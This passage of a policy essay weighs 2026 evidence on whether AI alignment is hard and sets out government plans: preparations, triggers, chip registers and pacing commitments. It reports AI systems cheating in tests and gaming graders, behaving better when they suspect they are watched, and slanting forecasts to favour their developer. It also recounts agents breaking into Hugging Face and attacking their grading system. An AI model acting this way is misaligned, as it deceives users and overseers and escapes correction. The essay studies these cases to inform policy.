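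The test setup was partly to blame. The model had internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards were turned off, so ordinary precautions would have kept the attack away from real people. The behaviour was also visible enough for people to find and study. For both reasons, the incident is better evidence about weak misaligned agents than about a superintelligence that hides its aims.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have corrected the fault, or the models may have become better at recognizing tests. AISI or Anthropic could help separate these explanations by publishing the attack rate for only the runs in which the model never mentioned a test, although a model can treat a run as a test without mentioning it.

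An incident of this kind was fairly likely in 2026 whether alignment is hard or easy, because developers were giving imperfect models more freedom to act. If the chance of such an incident was 60 per cent with hard alignment and 50 per cent with easy alignment, seeing one raises the estimated probability that alignment is hard from about 40 to about 44 per cent.

That last figure is only approximate, because multiplying the results together treats them as independent. Kutasov and colleagues, Lindsey and AISI all studied versions of Claude, and the same flaw in its training could have caused more than one of the results. The same evidence could reasonably support any figure from 35 to 50 per cent. With the original values in the break-even formula, prevention is still the better choice across that range. But if resilience would avoid 15 per cent of the misalignment loss, the break-even probability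 is 44 per cent, which falls within the range, and the year's experiments are too weak to show which option is better.

### What a cheating rate can tell us

In early December the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests in *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). The company gave AI agents tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
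|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The spread suggests that developers can reduce cheating. The two models that cheated least are also among the most capable on the market, so greater ability does not have to bring more cheating. Even Google's two models differ almost eightfold in their cheating rates. If current training methods made cheating unavoidable, the rates should have been much closer together.

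But a problem that some developers can solve is still dangerous if others do not try. People use the model that their bank or hospital has bought, which may not be the one that cheats least. The gap between a product that cheats in under 1 per cent of runs and one that cheats in over 60 per cent is a good argument for compulsory testing, even if alignment is easy.

Low rates also need careful interpretation. An agent that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred runs. If Gray Swan gave every scenario equal weight, the same average could come from a model that cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A buyer whose work resembled that one scenario would find the product very unreliable. A model that tries to please its grader may also cheat less when it suspects it is being checked, so the tracker alone cannot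 show whether Astra is more honest or only more careful when it might be caught.

The next generation of models should give a clearer answer. One of the reassuring results on the adviser's list was that a crude fault would not return in the next model, which has an 80 per cent chance of happening if alignment is easy and a 50 per cent chance if it is hard. If Astra's successor cheats as rarely on new scenarios, the estimated chance that alignment is hard should fall from 44 to 33 per cent. If cheating comes back, it should rise to about two-thirds. Until then, the spread of rates is better evidence about differences between developers than about how hard alignment is.

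### Why informed people still disagree

People who know this research well draw very different conclusions from it. At the start of 2026, Leike thought that alignment increasingly looked solvable. Hubinger, who works at the same company, had argued a few weeks earlier that it remained hard and unsolved. In September he put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

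These statements do not all answer the same question. Takeover is a broader danger than extinction, because it might leave people alive. Christiano also gave no number. A 10 per cent risk over ten years, if spread evenly, would be about 3 per cent over three, which few people would call high. Hubinger presumably expects the risk to rise over time, since more capable models should be more dangerous. Their views could be closer than they sound, but Christiano does seem to expect trouble sooner.

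Leike and Hubinger also largely agree about present models. Hubinger described most of them as fairly well aligned in his 2025 essay, and in September he still judged the risk from current ones to be low. Leike has cautioned that these models are not yet superhuman. In an interview that Qureshi summarised, the philosopher and AI researcher Owain Evans similarly considers today's alignment impressive but nowhere near reliable enough for AGI. In one of his experiments, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A user who wanted an objective forecast would have had no way to notice the difference.

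Readers disagree mainly about whether results on current models will carry over to much stronger ones, and this affects how much any experiment can change their minds. Suppose one reader is 90 per cent confident that such results carry over and another is 30 per cent confident, and both start with a 38 per cent chance that alignment is hard. If the results do not carry over, the results in *Teaching Claude Why* would have been equally likely whether alignment is easy or hard. After reading the paper, the first reader should therefore lower the estimate to 30 per cent and the second only to 35, even if they agree on every fact in it.

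The same discount applies to discouraging results. Someone who dismisses the advice training because Claude Sonnet 4 is not a superintelligence should also be cautious about drawing conclusions about superintelligence from a model that broke a promise in a programming test. On the same assumptions, the o3 result would raise the first reader's estimate from 38 to 45 per cent and the second reader's to 40.

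Experiments that find misbehaviour are more trustworthy as descriptions of the model tested than experiments that find good behaviour. A model has an incentive to look better than it is, but seldom to look worse, so misbehaviour is less likely to be an act. This does not make bad results more likely to apply to the next model, because developers work hardest on the faults they can see.

According to Forbes Australia, Christiano fears that training rewards models for high scores when it should reward them for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His worry depends on that trait carrying over. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to grow, because developers are doing more reinforcement learning and their models are getting better at recognising the situation they are in. Leike's optimism depends on good behaviour carrying over, at least to an AI that can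 be trusted with alignment research. Christiano and Leike could both be right about different traits, since training strengthens only the habits it keeps rewarding. A model could stay polite and harmless in conversation while getting steadily better at fooling the systems that score its work.

Hubinger's position depends on a kind of evidence that was scarce when he wrote his essay, but his concern becomes easier to test as developers do more training on the long tasks that worried him most. Before each long training run, developers could write down how they expect the new model to behave, using only what they know from its predecessor, and let an outside group compare the predictions with the results. If the predictions were accurate over several generations, sceptics would have to give more weight to experiments on current models. If they were repeatedly wrong, Leike would have less reason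 to expect that what works now will keep working.

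## Writing a plan that can change with the evidence

The experiments of 2026 could support any estimate from 35 to 50 per cent that alignment is hard, and the next generation of models may change that range. The adviser still has to commit the money and draft the bill now. A plan can leave room for later evidence if it has three parts:

- No-regret measures start at once, whatever anyone thinks about alignment.
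- Preparations make it possible to restrict AI development later. They include records of where AI chips are, tested methods of inspection, and legal powers.
- Triggers commit the government to a stated action if a stated observation occurs.

Software patches for hospitals, disease surveillance, and reserves of food and medicine belong in the first part of the plan. A moratorium belongs in the third part for someone not yet convinced that it is necessary. But a government that has made no preparations cannot carry out a moratorium when its trigger is met.

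### What it is worth to keep an option open

Preparing for prevention creates an option to act later, with no obligation to do so. Suppose we will soon learn whether a safety method that has worked on several generations of models also works on the next one. As before, the chance that it fails is 50 per cent if alignment is hard and 10 per cent if alignment is easy. The table uses the original values from the break-even formula, including a 20 per cent chance that prevention succeeds. Preparing preserves that chance during the wait. Without preparation, it falls to 5 per cent. The figures are in units of value and exclude the cost of preparing.

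| Chance that alignment is hard | Attempt prevention now | Prepare, then decide after the result | Wait without preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 15% | 12 | 12.1 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 82 | 82 | 6.7 |

Someone who puts the chance that alignment is hard at 5 per cent should not attempt prevention now, because it would lose 8 units on average. But there is a 12 per cent chance that the method fails, which would raise the estimate to 21 per cent and make prevention worth almost 24 units. The option to attempt prevention later is worth 12 per cent of that, or 2.8 units, so even an optimist should put some resources into preparing for it.

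At 50 per cent, prevention is the better choice whether or not the method fails, so waiting for the result gains nothing. Waiting could also lose a great deal, because someone might build a dangerous system in the meantime, and the table assumes that nobody does.

Some steps make it hard or impossible to change the plan later. A developer that releases a model's weights can't later withdraw or restrict them, while holding them back for six months only delays open use by that long. Selling chips without recording the buyers is almost as hard to undo, since inspectors would have to find the chips again. A hospital that dismisses the staff who can work without AI may need years to replace them. A preventive halt can also become permanent if there is no rule for ending it.

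In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a national strategy on similar reasoning. They want the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. To do this, they would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and build defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, but they would not try to restrict the pace of progress. Leaving the pace unrestricted is a weakness if alignment is hard, because the options last only while progress is slow enough for someone to use them.

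### What people who disagree can already support

In July 2025, people from both sides of the dispute over strong AGI spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term. To their surprise, they found none. The essay that followed in November, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists policies that both groups support.

Because they all consider alignment unsolved, they do not want it to be the last line of defence. They agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of government decisions or of critical systems such as data centres and nuclear weapons. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and governments to employ enough experts to follow the industry themselves. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence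 explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Only the *AI 2027* forecasters expect one, but both groups think rapid secret progress would be dangerous.

They disagree about the way strong AGI might arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody will produce it in a laboratory by enlarging language models, and that the need for real-world feedback would limit the pace of progress. The forecasters expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

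This disagreement suggests a trigger that both groups could accept, which is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. In a passage that the joint essay quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this. Record benchmark scores would make a poor trigger, because both groups expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and they disagree about what such scores show.

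The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, consulted more than 300 people at workshops on AI and global security. Its report, *Converging Risks* (2026), sorts opinion into three camps, which see AI as a mirage, a normal technology or a future autonomous power. It recommends policies that make sense under several of these views. Governments would first build their own expertise, then add better testing, controls on models and computing power, careful deployment in high-risk institutions, help for defenders, and resilience. The plan combines prevention and resilience, and FAS warns that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, paid for the work, although FAS says the views are the authors' own.

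FAS also gives policymakers five questions to ask about any proposal:

1. Does it treat people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves as the ones who act?
2. Which arguments, evidence and historical comparisons does it rely on?
3. Which risk or opportunity does it address?
4. What evidence would support or challenge the existence of that risk or opportunity?
5. Will that evidence arrive in time to change course, and can anyone speed it up?

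The last question is the most useful for writing triggers. A government can fund a trial inspection of a hidden chip cluster to get the results sooner. Because it cannot safely get early evidence of how a superintelligence behaves, a trigger has to use something that appears before that evidence does.

Forecast dates are also poor triggers. FAS (2026) reports that several participants at a January workshop noted that experts' AGI forecasts had moved earlier over time, and that they saw this as a reason to plan early. Yet the three *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their median dates later by two to four years during 2025. A law tied to such forecasts could take effect and lapse without any change in AI systems.

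Another RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), looks for agreement on aims. It argues that people need a way of living with AI that leaves them meaningful control, and enough stability between rival powers to build that way of living. These aims can help the adviser spot a bad plan, but not decide what to fund. For example, a halt enforced by missile strikes might protect human control but destroy the stability that control depends on. Fudan University in Shanghai has published a sympathetic summary of the paper that stresses keeping humanity's options open, which is a small sign of interest within China, whose consent any halt would need.

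### Preparing to slow down

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said in June that a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The Irish Times (2026) adds that the developers would need rules for starting and ending the pause, and someone to oversee it. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

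A plan can turn this request into four pieces of work:

- A chip register records who buys and resells advanced chips. It should start early, because each unrecorded sale makes it less complete.
- Trial inspections show whether inspectors could find a hidden cluster, and whether they could tell training from ordinary use without learning a company's secrets.
- Regular measurements show how fast development is moving. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.
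- A standby law lets a named official suspend a large training run, for example for 90 days, after which only the legislature can extend the order.

Passing the law in advance also answers part of Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to extraordinary measures, because legislators would have debated the power before an emergency. Governments sometimes act against individual models. Vonk (2026) mentions in a blog post, *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, that the American government pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. But withdrawing a product from customers is different from stopping a training run that nobody outside the company can see.

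### Testing the commitments of 2026

A complete trigger includes an observation, an action, a deadline, and a judge who has authority and does not benefit from the decision. None of the main commitments of autumn 2026 includes all four.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and also tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

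His plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as banks sometimes do for their supervisors. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support to do this, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

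Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law in November, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because he believes AI can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This commitment depends on a belief rather than an observation, and Anthropic itself would judge whether its belief had changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the hopeful view more than he argues for it. If Mowshowitz is right, outsiders cannot tell what would change Amodei's mind.

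Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. When he wrote, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public. A leading company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still benefit from rules that keep its rivals behind. The adviser can use Anthropic's proposals, but someone other than Anthropic should set the limits.

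OpenAI's proposal comes closer to a real trigger. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next word in a text, so a lower figure means better predictions. A perplexity of 8 means the predictions are as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely words. Developers usually track the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.1 when perplexity is 8.

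Under Pachocki's plan, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI backed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

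Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss as a limit. Loss describes a model after its first stage of training on text, before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

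The last fault is the most serious for alignment. In the o3 experiment, the model's pull towards its grader grew during reinforcement learning. A developer that stopped just short of the loss limit and used the saved computing power for reinforcement learning could produce a more dangerous model that still complied with the limit. A limit would therefore need a second measurement on the finished model, and perhaps a cap on the computing power used for reinforcement learning. The milestone for understanding and monitoring needs to be defined just as carefully, because a precise limit is of little use if each developer can decide for itself that it has reached the milestone and may cross the limit.

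The American government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

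Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies agreed to external audits as well as internal ones. Outside auditors could judge independently, but a voluntary accord does not require a company to stop training after a bad audit. The White House is considering making the framework binding, which would give legislators a chance to add that requirement.

| Commitment | What would set it off | What would follow | Who would judge |
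|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's promise to stop | Anthropic no longer believes AI can be built safely | Anthropic stops | Anthropic |
| Pachocki's limits | The next model would cross a common limit | The developer waits for better monitoring | Each developer, unless they agree on someone else |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Internal and outside auditors, and company boards |

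### Plans for three readers

Suppose three readers put the chance of hard alignment at 5, 15 and 50 per cent. The second is the engineer, and the third could be the adviser, using the top of the range that the evidence supports. Each has five units of money and one bill. They divide the money according to the earlier calculation with diminishing returns.

| | 5% | 15% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 3 on resilience, 2 on preparations | 3 on resilience, 2 on preparations | 2 on resilience, 3 on preparations and treaty negotiations |
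| The bill | Disclosure, audits and a chip register | The same, with a standby power to suspend training | The same, with authority to join an international halt |
| Weights of the most capable models | Release after defenders have had a fixed time to prepare | Release only after outside tests as well | No release |
| Result that calls for more prevention | A proven safety method fails (estimate rises to 21%) | Researchers catch a model hiding a long-term aim of its own (35%) | None needed: negotiations start now |
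| Result that calls for less | Alignment training carries over to very different situations (2%) | The same (6%) | The same, and two other reassuring results (9%) |

The three readers' budgets differ by only one unit. All three would pay for hospital patching, replacing old cryptography, research on how to judge safety work, and the chip register, and all would keep AI from having sole control of a power grid. The readers differ much more over the law. Negotiating a treaty costs little money, but it takes up political attention and could do harm if it fails, so only the reader at 50 per cent should begin now.

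The optimist's plan would suit someone like the journalist Carl Franzen. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), he fears what people will do with AI far more than what AI will do by itself, though he still supports international cooperation on AI security. He expects a very powerful AI to value humanity, and other well-aligned AIs to help people fight one that does not. If alignment is hard, those well-aligned AIs may not exist, so even the optimist's plan includes preparations.

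The results in the last two rows would move a reader from one column to another. If a proven safety method fails, the optimist's estimate rises to 21 per cent. That is above both the 9 per cent at which attempting prevention becomes better than doing nothing and the 12 per cent at which it becomes better than resilience, so the engineer's plan becomes the better fit. If the engineer learns that a model has hidden a long-term aim, the engineer's estimate becomes 35 per cent, which is closer to the third column. The reader at 50 per cent needs three reassuring results to fall below 12 per cent: training that carries over, a crude fault that stays fixed in the next model, and inspectors who find an aim that another team planted. Together these would bring the reader's estimate to 9 per cent if they were independent, so they should come from different developers.

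Preparations can also stop being worthwhile. If the optimist's estimate fell to 2 per cent, even the sudden failure of a safety method would raise it only to about 8 per cent, which would still be too low to justify attempting prevention. The optimist could then stop paying for trial inspections and keep the chip register only if it helped against misuse.

### How such plans fail

A developer or minister might loosen a threshold as soon as a model reaches it. The warning sign is a new definition introduced shortly after a model scores close to the old threshold. OpenAI wants its limits to evolve, which is reasonable because measurements improve, but changing limits make this failure easier to disguise. One remedy is to apply any loosened threshold only from the next generation of models, and to have an outside group publish each result under both the old and new rules. That group also needs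 the right to speak publicly about its assessment. When METR assessed Anthropic, it could not publish much of its evidence, but it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

A plan may also contain measures that have public endorsements but no budget and no one assigned to carry them out. Industry funding only partly solves this problem. In June Amodei announced that Anthropic would put substantial funds behind its own legislative proposal on testing frontier models. This could help a bill pass, but it also gives the company influence over the tests it will face. Public money should pay for at least the people who set the thresholds and check the results.

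Some triggers depend on observations that nobody is making. A promise to act if a model hides its aims can't be kept unless someone regularly looks inside models for hidden aims. The adviser can check whether anyone does by asking for the latest measurement and its date. If nobody can supply one, the trigger will not go off even if the next model hides its aims.

Finally, a trigger may be met when nobody has the authority to act on it. An auditor might inform the company, which informs a ministry, which finds that it can only ask for a meeting. An inexpensive rehearsal would expose this problem. The adviser gives officials an invented test result and counts the days until someone could lawfully order a training run to stop. If that takes longer than the plan allows, the legislature should change the law before it spends more on detecting the danger.
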